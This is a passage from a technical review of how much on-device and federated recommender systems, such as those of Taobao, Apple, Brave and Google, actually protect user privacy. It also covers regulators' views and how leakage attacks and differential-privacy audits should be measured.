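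A second version, described in *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), handles easy cases on the phone and sends ambiguous ones to a stronger service. That service needs a record of what the shopper has done, so the phone presumably uploads at least a condensed history in those cases. The system typically condenses about 300 recorded events to 25. Taobao also improves the phone's model using cases where the phone and cloud models give different answers. Finding these cases requires both models' answers for the same shopper.

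Kuaishou, a short-video app on the scale of a billion users, works much like EdgeRec. *Real-time Short Video Recommendation on Mobile Devices* (Gong, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes how the phone reorders the remaining videos after every swipe, using the server's predictions and the viewer's latest reactions. The phone then uploads its logs for training and analysis. The paper mentions federated training as a way to keep data local, but focuses on a tiny model that can react in real time.

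Researchers nevertheless cite these systems as evidence that on-device recommenders can protect privacy. The 2024 tutorial by Yin and colleagues lists "private" as the first promise of such recommenders, on the grounds that they don't need to send data elsewhere for analysis. It then gives Kuaishou and EdgeRec as working examples, although both companies' papers describe phones sending data to the cloud for analysis.

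### Apple and Brave

Apple has used a method called federated tuning to personalise news. The phone ranks articles with an algorithm that has a few adjustable settings, such as how quickly an article's score fades with age. Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, describe how Apple chooses these settings:

1. The phone records which headlines its owner tapped and which they saw but ignored.
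2. Apple's server sends a range of values for each setting.
3. The phone tries random combinations and calculates how badly each one predicts the owner's taps.
4. It sends back the combinations and their errors, without the reading history.
5. The server looks for a group of similar combinations with low errors, narrows the ranges and repeats the process.

In a live test in Apple's Stocks app, which includes news headlines, settings found in this way increased daily article views by about 2%.

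The errors contain some information about the reader. If a phone's predictions are best when scores fade within hours, its owner probably reads mostly breaking news. But the phone reports on only 6 to 11 settings, none of which corresponds to a particular article, so the server receives far less information than it would from an update to thousands of item embeddings.

A device takes part only if its owner has opted in. The phone limits how much history it stores, and owners can inspect what it has sent. Apple removes IP addresses and other identifiers from the results, but stores each phone's results separately.

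For training neural networks, Apple adds stronger protections. Phones add noise to their updates and encrypt them, and an aggregation service decrypts and combines them in memory before adding more noise. Apple chose not to use secure aggregation, and Paulik and colleagues note that its overhead grows with the square of the number of devices, which in practice limits each group to hundreds. Newer protocols from Google, discussed below, aim to avoid some of these problems. Apple's research page for *Private and Personalized Histogram Estimation in a Federated Setting* lists a case study of private federated learning from February 2025, so the programme was still active then, but this doesn't show whether Apple still tunes news in the same way.

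Researchers at the browser company Brave designed a federated recommender system. In Minto, Haller and colleagues (2021), *Stronger Privacy for Federated Collaborative Filtering with Implicit Feedback*, each phone adds local noise and limits how many updates it sends, and a network of proxies removes the senders' identities and shuffles the updates. When Brave announced this work, it presented news recommendations as a service that the method would make possible in the future, yet Brave is often cited as a user of federated recommendation, including in the tutorial by Yin and colleagues.

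The news service that Brave now describes is simpler and exposes less. Every browser downloads the same file of recent articles, and Brave says all learning and personalisation happen in the browser, using the reader's browsing history and the publishers they follow. This full-download approach is practical because a day's news is a small catalogue. Brave doesn't learn which articles a reader prefers, but a publisher can still see visits to its own site.

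Developing such features can still require collecting some data centrally. In a study of when to show adverts, the University of Cambridge, working with Brave and the federated-learning company Flower, asked volunteers to record data on their devices for 28 days and then choose whether to submit it to the researchers.

A Firefox system came closer to ordinary federated training. Browsers sent back updates to a shared model that ranks address-bar suggestions, and the model saved users about half a character of typing per search. *Federated Learning for Ranking Browser History Suggestions* (2019) presents the system as private because no personal data reaches the server, but leaves differential privacy and secure aggregation to future work. That reasoning is unsafe because, as the attacks on updates show, updates can reveal personal data.

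| System | What happens on the device | What reaches the operator | Documented protections | Latest evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRec, Taobao | Reranking | Behaviour logs for cloud training | None in the description of the system | 2022 |
| RecGPT-Mobile, Taobao | Writing search queries | Queries, and in the second version the harder requests; training uses central logs | Limits on which data fields the model may use | Live test and second version, both 2026 |
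| Kuaishou | Reranking | Logs for training and analysis | None in the description of the system | 2022 |
| Apple news | Ranking, and testing settings | Settings and their errors | Opt-in, encrypted connections, removal of identifiers, limits on stored history | 2021 for news |
| Brave News | Ranking and all personalisation | A request for the same file that everyone gets | No central record of reading or browsing | Brave's current description |

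### What users cannot see

The protections in the table depend on the operator doing what it promised. An expert can take an app apart and check what it sends, but can't see what happens on the server. If Apple's aggregation service kept a copy of every decrypted update, or failed to add noise, nothing on the phone would look different.

Google had the same problem with the federated system it used to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that phone owners could check "with substantial effort" whether the app used secure aggregation, but could not verify what the server did. Their new system is designed to make the server's programs open to inspection. It has already trained models for Gboard, which suggests words rather than products or videos.

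The system relies on trusted execution environments, the sealed parts of a processor that FEDORA also needs. The processor encrypts the memory that a program uses, so that the machine's owner can't simply read it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the exact software it has loaded. Training works like this:

1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the full training program and a fingerprint of the software that will run it.
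2. The phone requests an encryption key from a key service, which also runs in trusted execution environments. It checks that both the key service's software and the policy are in the public log.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it to the policy and uploads it.
4. When a server wants to process the data, the key service checks the server's attestation. It releases the decryption key only if the software matches the policy.
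5. The main server runs the training program and shares the work among other sealed servers, after checking their attestations too.
6. The program adds noise and releases the trained model. The key service can also make the uploaded data unreadable after a set time, such as 30 days, although it enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

The key service also records what the program has already released. Without this record, an operator could run the same training round many times and average out the noise, much as London's attack does with repeated requests. Suppose a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It can restart from round 200 or later, but not from round 190, because it would then reach round 200 again and release a second version of that round's model with different noise.

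### Training moves back to the cloud

In Google's earlier system, phones calculated gradients and uploaded those. In the new one, they upload the training data itself.

| | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| What a phone uploads | Gradients, in each round it joins | Encrypted training data, once |
| Where the gradients are calculated | On the phone | On sealed servers |
| What outsiders can inspect | The app | The app and the server's programs |
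| What the operator could see if the protection failed | Individual gradients | Raw training data |

Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning. They use a definition from 2024 that requires people to keep control over their data and over which programs may use it, but doesn't require the data to stay on the device. This is a big change from the 2019 definition in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, in which each client keeps its raw data and sends only updates. Under the 2024 definition, a company can truthfully say it uses federated learning while collecting all its users' raw data in encrypted form.

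Cloud training isn't necessarily worse for privacy. EdgeRec ranks items on the phone, yet Taobao can read the logs, while Google's new system trains in the cloud on data that Google shouldn't be able to read. Knowing where training happens is therefore less useful than knowing who can decrypt the data, which programs may process it and what those programs release.

The move also has practical benefits, because a phone needs to be available only long enough to upload its data. When Google trained a Japanese language model with the earlier system, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices contributed over 38 days. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

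Having all the data in advance also lets the program spread each person's contributions evenly, so it needs less noise for the same privacy guarantee. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model from the new system performed as well as the existing one on measures such as typing speed. Its privacy budget was about a third as large, at 0.215 instead of 0.641. The improvement is smaller in terms of ε, which falls from about 7.5 to 4.2 by a standard conversion with δ at 10⁻⁸.

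The program on the sealed server adds all the noise itself, so fake participants can't weaken it as they can when each phone adds a share.

No one has yet shown that the system works for a large recommender. The biggest models Google has trained with it have 10 million parameters, enough for 64-number embeddings of about 150,000 items. A catalogue of ten million items would need 640 million parameters. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may require graphics processors inside the sealed environment and faster communication between servers.

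### What users still have to trust

Users first have to trust the hardware. The system uses AMD and Intel processors, and its guarantees hold only if the processors' protections work as intended. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* acknowledges this about an earlier system of the same kind. An attacker who found a way to read sealed memory or forge attestations could get the raw data, which is more revealing than the gradients in the old system. The keys expire, which limits how much an attacker could decrypt later.

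An operator may also learn something without breaking into the sealed memory, by using side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or patterns of memory use. Daly and colleagues list side channels as a known limitation. They also note that the operator can currently see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, but not their contents.

Side channels could be a bigger problem for recommenders than for keyboards, because memory addresses could reveal which items are in a person's history. A recommender trained on Google's system would probably need protection like FEDORA's, which can add a lot of time to each round.

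Someone also has to read the published code, because attestation proves which program is running but not that the program protects anyone. Whoever writes the program is responsible for making its output anonymous. Daly and colleagues include a short sample program, meant only to show how the interface works, that adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a running total. This isn't proper differential privacy, because some results would be possible only if a particular person's data were included, but the sealed servers would run it as they would a sound program.

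Google allows programs to load settings and private data-processing steps that are not in the public log, which makes the code harder to review. Reviewers can check how the published program uses these unpublished parts, and the design is meant to keep the guarantee intact whatever they contain. But users who can't read code still depend on someone competent having checked the published program.

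Finally, the phone's own software checks the key service and the policy. If the operator writes that software, users have to trust that it makes these checks and doesn't also send the data elsewhere. An outside expert can test this, but would need to repeat the test after each update.

Other designs rely less heavily on one protection. Daly and colleagues describe Papaya, a system at Meta in which phones compute gradients and a trusted execution environment only combines them. If the hardware protection failed, an attacker would get gradients, not raw data. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines secure aggregation with trusted execution environments to collect statistics from phones. In principle, this combination could keep individual contributions hidden even if one of the protections failed.

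### When updates and models count as personal data

European data protection law applies to personal data, meaning information about someone who can be identified. If updates were anonymous, an operator could store and share them much more freely. *TechDispatch Federated Learning* (June 2025) examines whether they are. It is a joint paper by Spain's data protection agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper is a technical briefing, not a policy position, but it gives a good idea of how regulators approach the subject.

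The two authorities warn against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous. For updates, they suggest asking whether anyone could extract information about a person whose data the system trained on. The responsible organisation has to answer this for its own system, and should do so at the design stage. If extraction is possible, it needs suitable safeguards.

They also write that reconstructing training data from updates is difficult and may be impossible in most cases. That may be true of federated learning in general, but it is too optimistic for recommenders that send unprotected updates. RAIFLE recovered nearly all the films people had watched from single updates, at least early in training. By the authorities' own test, such updates should count as personal data. The case for treating updates as anonymous is much stronger when the server sees only a noisy sum over thousands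 of people.

The same case-by-case approach applies to the finished model. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued an opinion on when AI models count as anonymous. The opinion also covers the consequences of developing a model unlawfully, according to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. In guidance on federated learning for drug development, the law firm Hogan Lovells applies the opinion to updates and concludes, like the EDPS, that each system needs its own assessment.

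British guidance is more specific about the threats. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) advises organisations to consider attackers who observe gradients, follow changes in the model over time, see a single client's update or manipulate the model. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on recommenders in all four situations. The guidance also points out that federated learning doesn't stop personal information from leaking through the model's output, and recommends combining it with differential privacy.

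Keeping data on the phone helps an operator meet some of its legal duties. The EDPS paper notes that it reduces how much personal data changes hands, makes the data harder to reuse for another purpose, and makes it very unlikely that one breach would expose everyone's training data. These benefits are largest for a service like Brave News, whose operator has no other copy of the data, and small for Taobao's shoppers, because Taobao still has the logs.

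Training on someone's phone still counts as data processing, so the operator needs a valid legal basis and has to explain what it is doing, use no more data than necessary and keep the data secure. Federated learning doesn't reduce the amount of data the phone uses. The EDPS paper suggests that local data makes consent easier to manage, since people can withdraw it and delete the history on their own device, but this doesn't settle what happens to the shared model, which may already have learned from that history.

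The EDPS paper lists trusted execution environments among the possible safeguards, but much of its case for federated learning depends on raw data staying on the device. That argument doesn't apply directly to Google's new design, in which phones upload raw data in encrypted form. The operator would instead have to show that the encryption, the published programs and the noise together prevent it from learning about individuals.

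## What leakage measurements can and cannot show

Regulators expect each operator to judge whether anyone could extract personal information from its updates or models. An operator can attack its own system and count what the attack recovers, which gives a lower bound on leakage because a better attack may recover more. It can also add noise and use differential privacy to calculate an upper bound that holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. The true leakage lies between the two bounds, and the gap is often very wide.

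### The gap between attacks and guarantees

The noise tests by Pham and colleagues show how wide the gap can be. An attack's AUC is its chance of picking out the chosen item from a pair. This is like answering a 50:50 question about Ana's data, so the same limit applies, and the AUC can't exceed e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε) if δ is zero.

| ε for one update | Highest AUC the guarantee allows | RAIFLE on MovieLens-100K | RAIFLE on Steam-200K |
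|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

At an ε of 20, the differential privacy guarantee allows an almost perfect attack, yet RAIFLE did little better than chance. An operator who relied on that result would be assuming that nobody will build a better attack, which is unsafe given how far RAIFLE outperformed the attack before it.

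### A defence that passed its own test

Yuan and colleagues' regularisation defence uses a penalty to keep item embeddings close to the versions the phone received. They tested it only against their own attack. With the penalty at full strength, the attack's F1 score against Fed-NCF fell to 0.21 on both MovieLens and Steam, about the same as random guessing. The recommender's hit rate fell only from 37% to 35% on MovieLens and from 66% to 60% on Steam.

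The researchers concluded that the defence reduced the attack to random guessing in all cases, but their Amazon results contradict this. Against Fed-NCF, the attack still scored between 0.31 and 0.34 at the defence's three strongest settings, compared with 0.20 for random guessing. Against Fed-LightGCN, increasing the defence's penalty tenfold raised the attack's score from 0.23 to 0.33.

Pham and colleagues then ran RAIFLE against Fed-NCF with the defence switched on. RAIFLE scored 0.38 on MovieLens and 0.32 on Steam, well above the older attack's 0.21. Without the defence it had scored 0.98 and 0.92, so the defence still removed most of what RAIFLE could reveal.

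The two attacks' F1 scores are hard to compare because the older attack flags about as many items as the user chose, whereas RAIFLE flags every item whose estimated label is above 0.5, however many that is. When the user chose one item in five, flagging a random fifth of the items gives an F1 of 0.20, flagging a random half gives 0.29 and flagging everything gives 0.33. The Steam score of 0.32 therefore doesn't prove leakage, while the MovieLens score of 0.38 is slightly better than blind guessing could achieve. An AUC would have been more informative, but Pham and colleagues used F1 because the older attack doesn't rank items.

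The community-inference tests by Belal and colleagues are better evidence that the defence leaks. Phones in those tests used the same kind of limit, which is designed to hide individual items, but the server still found about 40% of each community, so the limit did not hide what kind of items those people liked.

A fair test also needs an attacker who knows about the defence. The server normally sets the training procedure, so it could include the penalty when it simulates a phone's training. *Learning to Invert* (2022) makes the same point about image and text models. Some earlier defences delete small gradient values or keep only the signs, which defeats attacks that expect exact gradients. The paper's attack instead trains a neural network to reconstruct data from gradients, and the network can adapt to a defence if its training examples include it.

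### Low scores against a single attack

The evaluation of FedCRF, the system for shops by Guo and colleagues, has the same weakness. Its low attack scores come from a single method based on similar products. The researchers varied only the number of similar products, and the attack was less effective when it used more of them. They did not run the attack on a version of the system without their protections, so the scores can't show whether the design protects customers or the attack would have failed anyway.

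*MDiffFR* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports high reconstruction error instead of a low F1. The system recommends videos that nobody has watched yet. A language model on the server turns each video's description into a list of numbers, called text features. A generative model uses these to produce an item embedding, which the server sends to phones. The attacker knows the text features of 20% of the videos and trains a neural network to recover the rest from the embeddings. On all four datasets, the network's guesses had almost no similarity to the real features.

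We can infer very little about the leakage of user data from this result, because the attack tries to recover descriptions of videos rather than viewing histories. These descriptions are often public, and the server already has them. Fu and colleagues also prove, under some assumptions, that random noise in the generative model limits how much an embedding can reveal about the text features, which gives a kind of upper bound, but only on the leakage of descriptions.

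The near-zero similarity also raises doubts about the attack. Text features from BERT, the language model used here, tend to point in broadly similar directions even for unrelated texts. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, always guessing the average of the known features, without using the embeddings, would probably have scored well above zero and so beaten the network.

In a separate test, Fu and colleagues added noise to the item embeddings that phones upload. Recall fell from 19.2% without noise to 15.4% at a noise level of 10, then rose to 17.2% at a level of 50. They concluded that the system can have differential privacy without losing much accuracy. But they reported no ε and did not attack the noisy embeddings, so the test measured only accuracy.

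### How rare the chosen items are

An attack can work well in an experiment and still be nearly useless in practice, because chosen items usually make up a much larger share of the experiment's data than of a real catalogue. Suppose an attack flags 90% of the items a person chose (its true-positive rate) and 5% of the items they didn't (its false-positive rate). The table shows how it would perform on a single update with four negative samples per chosen item, and on the whole Steam-200K catalogue, of which the average user has chosen 0.59%.

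| | One update | Whole catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate items | 100 | 5,134 |
| Items the person chose | 20 | 30 |
| Chosen items flagged | 18 | 27 |
| Other items flagged | 4 | 255 |
| Precision | 82% | 10% |

The attack distinguishes chosen items from others equally well in both columns, and its AUC could be identical. But over the whole catalogue, nine in ten of the items it flags as chosen were not chosen. Reaching 82% precision there would require lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.12%.

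A server that receives a plain federated update can see which items it involves, so the server faces the easier problem in the first column. Someone with only the finished model has to search the whole catalogue. Hiding which items an update involves is therefore useful even if it doesn't hide the labels, because the server must then search the whole catalogue too.

### Why averages hide exposed people

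Leakage is also uneven, so an attack with low overall accuracy can still leave a few people with no protection. For example, an attack that identifies ten people in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random about the other 990 would be only 50.5% accurate.

For this reason, many researchers now report how many training records an attack finds when it may wrongly flag only a tiny share of records outside the training data, such as 0.1%. *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this for several attacks on federated image models. One attack on a model trained on photographs of skin conditions had an AUC of only 0.52 but found 32% of the training images at that threshold. For the AUC to be so low, the attack must have ranked most of the remaining training images below typical images from outside the training data.

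An attack can also have a high AUC but find few of the training images. A different attack, against another model trained on the same collection, had an AUC of 0.89 but found only 5.6% of them. Judged by AUC, it would seem far more dangerous than the attack that found 32%.

These experiments involved 5 to 30 clients with at least 1,000 images each, so the numbers don't apply to phones with a few dozen interactions, though the lesson about averages does. Measuring such low false-positive rates also takes a lot of data. With 1,000 records from outside the training data, a rate of 0.1% is a single false alarm, and one more would double the measured rate.

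### Detecting a training record or guessing a taste

A correct guess about someone's purchase doesn't prove that the model revealed it. The survey by He and colleagues points out that two people with similar interests may get similar recommendations even if the system trained on only one of them, and that popular items may appear in anyone's list. If a person has bought nine novels in a series, nearly any recommender could guess that they own the tenth.

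If an attacker could guess a person's purchase just as well from a model that had never seen it, training on phones would not prevent the guess, and neither would deleting the purchase from the training data. Differential privacy doesn't promise to prevent such a guess either. But if the attack succeeds only when the purchase was in the training data, training caused the leak.

An attack may correctly identify a person's interactions because the model was trained on them or because they fit the person's tastes. To separate these explanations, researchers can randomly withhold some of each person's real interactions from training. MINER's test lacked this control. Tastes predict the withheld and included interactions equally well, so any difference in the attack's results between the two groups must come from training.

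The distinction matters less for updates because a phone computes each one from one person's data. Anything the server infers from an update, even a general taste for horror films, therefore comes from that person's data.

### A risk score for each interaction

He, Gu and Chen (2025), in *RecPS*, build this control into a privacy score for individual interactions. The score relies on their attack RecLiRA, which adapts a method for attacking classifiers. It works like this:

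1. The operator trains about 500 shadow recommenders, each on a random half of the interactions. About 250 of them have therefore trained on any particular interaction.
2. Each recommender predicts the probability p that the person would choose the item. The operator calculates how decisive the prediction is, q = |2p − 1|, and converts it to log(q ÷ (1 − q)), which roughly follows a normal distribution.
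3. From about 30 examples, the operator estimates what this value looks like when a recommender has not trained on the interaction.
4. If a recommender's value is unusually high by that standard, the attack concludes that it did train on the interaction.
5. The operator tries many thresholds for "unusually high" and picks the one with the highest ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate. The score is the natural logarithm of that ratio.

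For example, the attack might correctly flag 125 of the 250 recommenders trained on a purchase and wrongly flag one of the 250 that weren't. The rates are 50% and 0.4%, so the score is ln(125), or about 4.8. Both groups make predictions about the same person and item, so the person's tastes cannot explain the difference.

He and colleagues tested RecLiRA on film ratings and on Amazon data for music and beauty products. Its AUC was above 0.9 in every test and about 0.99 on the Amazon data, much higher than that of a version of MINER they adapted to the same recommenders. Users' scores ranged from 4.06 to 4.97, so the true-positive rate was typically 58 to 144 times the false-positive rate.

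The scores are less precise than they appear. With about 250 recommenders that did not train on an interaction, the lowest nonzero false-positive rate the method can measure is 0.4%, so no score can exceed ln(250), or about 5.5. The reported scores are close to that ceiling, so many of them probably depend on one or two false positives. Picking the best threshold after seeing the results also pushes scores up. They may be good enough to rank interactions by risk, but an auditor shouldn't treat them as firm lower bounds on ε.

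A user's score is the average over their interactions. Under differential privacy, the limits for separate interactions add up, but He and colleagues chose the average to avoid overstating the risk for people with long histories. The average can badly understate the risk from one revealing purchase. For example, a person with 99 interactions that score 1 and one that scores 5 would get 1.04. The score for an individual purchase is more useful to someone worried about that purchase.

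The interaction scores can help people decide what to delete. On the music data, removing everything from the 5% of users with the highest scores lowered one recommender's hit rate by 37%. Removing only the riskiest 70% of those users' interactions lowered it by 16% and brought all of those users below the original cutoff. After some people's data was deleted, most of the remaining users' scores stayed the same or fell, but 10% to 20% rose slightly, so a person's score can become outdated even if their own data doesn't change.

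He and colleagues write that they cannot calculate such scores for federated recommenders, because the operator doesn't have the records needed to check the attack's results. Moving data onto phones makes leakage harder to measure as well as to exploit. To measure it, an auditor could use histories shared by volunteers or invented ones.

### Testing a stated epsilon with planted records

An auditor who invents records and adds a random selection of them to the training data knows exactly which ones the system trained on. This makes it possible to test a stated ε. Ignoring δ, an attack's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, or in the form He and colleagues give:

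ln(true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate) ≤ ε

Suppose an auditor creates 1,000 fake accounts, each with a random list of items, and includes 500 of them in training. An attack then flags 150 of the included accounts (30%) and 5 of the others (1%). The ratio of these rates is 30, and its natural log, about 3.4, is an estimated lower bound on ε. If the operator had promised an ε of 1 for whole users, the attack should have flagged no more than about 2.7% of the included accounts.

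Five false alarms are few enough that luck could matter. Allowing for sampling error, the true-positive rate might be as low as 26% and the false-positive rate as high as 2.3%, which still gives about 2.4. The promise would almost certainly be false, perhaps because of a programming mistake. (Strictly, the limit applies to one record over many training runs. Planting many records in one run is much cheaper, but the auditor then has to allow for their effects on one another.)

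Random lists can't be predicted from anyone's tastes, so the attack can succeed only by detecting that a list was used in training. They are also more unusual than real histories, which may make them easier to detect. They therefore suit a test of ε, which has to hold for the most unusual person, but may exaggerate the risk to a typical person.

The records an auditor plants must match the unit that the privacy guarantee covers. If ε applies to whole users, the auditor needs to add fake accounts, and if it applies to single interactions, extra items in otherwise fixed histories. An ε for a single update has to be tested on single updates. In federated training, the auditor can run its own phones and include or leave out their planted histories at random, without seeing anyone else's data.

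Passing an audit doesn't prove that the stated ε is right, since a stronger attack might have exceeded the limit. But a failed audit can reveal an error that isn't apparent from the formula. For instance, if Parsarad and Wagner's local noise never added fake films, an auditor could flag every reported film as real and make no mistakes, which no finite ε allows unless δ is very large.

### How realistic the experiments are

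*SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, by Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), is the most sceptical review of attacks on updates. They studied attacks that reconstruct training images from gradients and found them "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible".

In one test, an attack tried to recover four small images. The reconstruction scored 0.02 after one local training step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight, and the researchers consider anything above 0.1 unrecognisable. The attacks worked only early in training and often missed important details, such as the time on a clock. Rounding the gradients more coarsely, which many systems already do to save bandwidth, stopped them.

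Attacks on recommender updates may be more practical than this suggests, because the private information they try to recover is much smaller. Du and colleagues prove that if the training data contains more numbers than the gradient, different data can produce exactly the same gradient, so no attack can be sure which data produced it. A batch of 64 colour images at 128 by 128 pixels contains over three million numbers. In RAIFLE, by contrast, an update contains far more numbers than the server has to find. The review itself treats inferring labels as a separate problem from reconstructing data, and mentions purchase histories as an example of sensitive labels.

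| Condition | Reconstructing images | Inferring choices in a recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Several local steps | Attacks fail after a few | RAIFLE succeeded after 20 passes |
| Attacker knows the training settings | Usually not | Usually, because the server chooses them |
| Late in training | Attacks fail | MGradInv became weaker; RAIFLE's tests used untrained models |
| Rounded or compressed updates | Attacks fail | Little evidence |

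Du and colleagues also rank attackers' assumptions by how realistic they are, ranging from access to information that any server has to the ability to tamper with the model. They consider tampering unrealistic because clients could easily spot altered parameters. Pham and colleagues instead changed item features, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary product testing.

The review's warning about the stage of training applies to recommenders, but the limits on image attacks may not last. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have extended such attacks to large batches and to leakage that builds up over many rounds.

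### Comparing cloud and device directly

None of the studies discussed so far measures leakage from cloud and on-device training with the same data, the same observer and equally accurate models. The closest ones each leave out something important:

- The Huawei team trained similar models both ways but compared only their accuracy.
- Fu and colleagues also compared accuracy, and their federated system beat four centralised ones in most tests. The systems used different algorithms, so the results don't isolate the effect of where training happens.
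- Belal and colleagues measured leakage to a federated server and to peers, but not from a model trained in the cloud.
- RecPS measures leakage from centrally trained models only, and FedMIA from federated ones only.

There is therefore no direct experimental basis for a claim that on-device training cuts leakage by a particular percentage. If the observer is the operator, the cloud side of the comparison needs no experiment, because the operator already has the records. For everyone else, the answer is less obvious. A suitable test could go like this:

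1. Take one dataset and randomly withhold half of each person's interactions. Add fake accounts with random histories, and leave half of those out of training too.
2. Train the same model in the cloud and across simulated phones, with and without noise that gives the same ε for a whole user. Adjust the training until the recommendations are equally accurate.
3. Give each observer only what it would really receive. The federated server gets individual updates or their sum, another participant gets the shared model from every round it joins, and an outsider gets either the finished model or some recommendation lists.
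4. For each observer, use the strongest known attack, adapted to any defence. Run a simple taste predictor alongside it for comparison.
5. Report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with error ranges from repeated runs, and show the most exposed people separately from the average.

Comparing leakage between models of equal accuracy is essential because a model that has learned less usually leaks less. In the RecPS experiments, LightGCN's hit rate was 10% to 20% better than neural collaborative filtering's, and its users had higher risk scores. A federated model could therefore look safer than a cloud model only because it was less accurate. Adding noise could also make a model look safer for this reason, so researchers should also compare a noisy model with one made equally inaccurate by stopping its training early.

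MovieLens-1M would be large enough to test whether an attack can detect single interactions at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Withholding half of its million ratings from training leaves about 500,000 for measuring false alarms, and 0.1% of those is 500. Testing whether an attack can detect that a person's data was used at all would need a much larger dataset. MovieLens-1M has only 6,040 users, so if researchers withheld half of them, a 0.1% rate would be three false alarms, too few to estimate the rate reliably.
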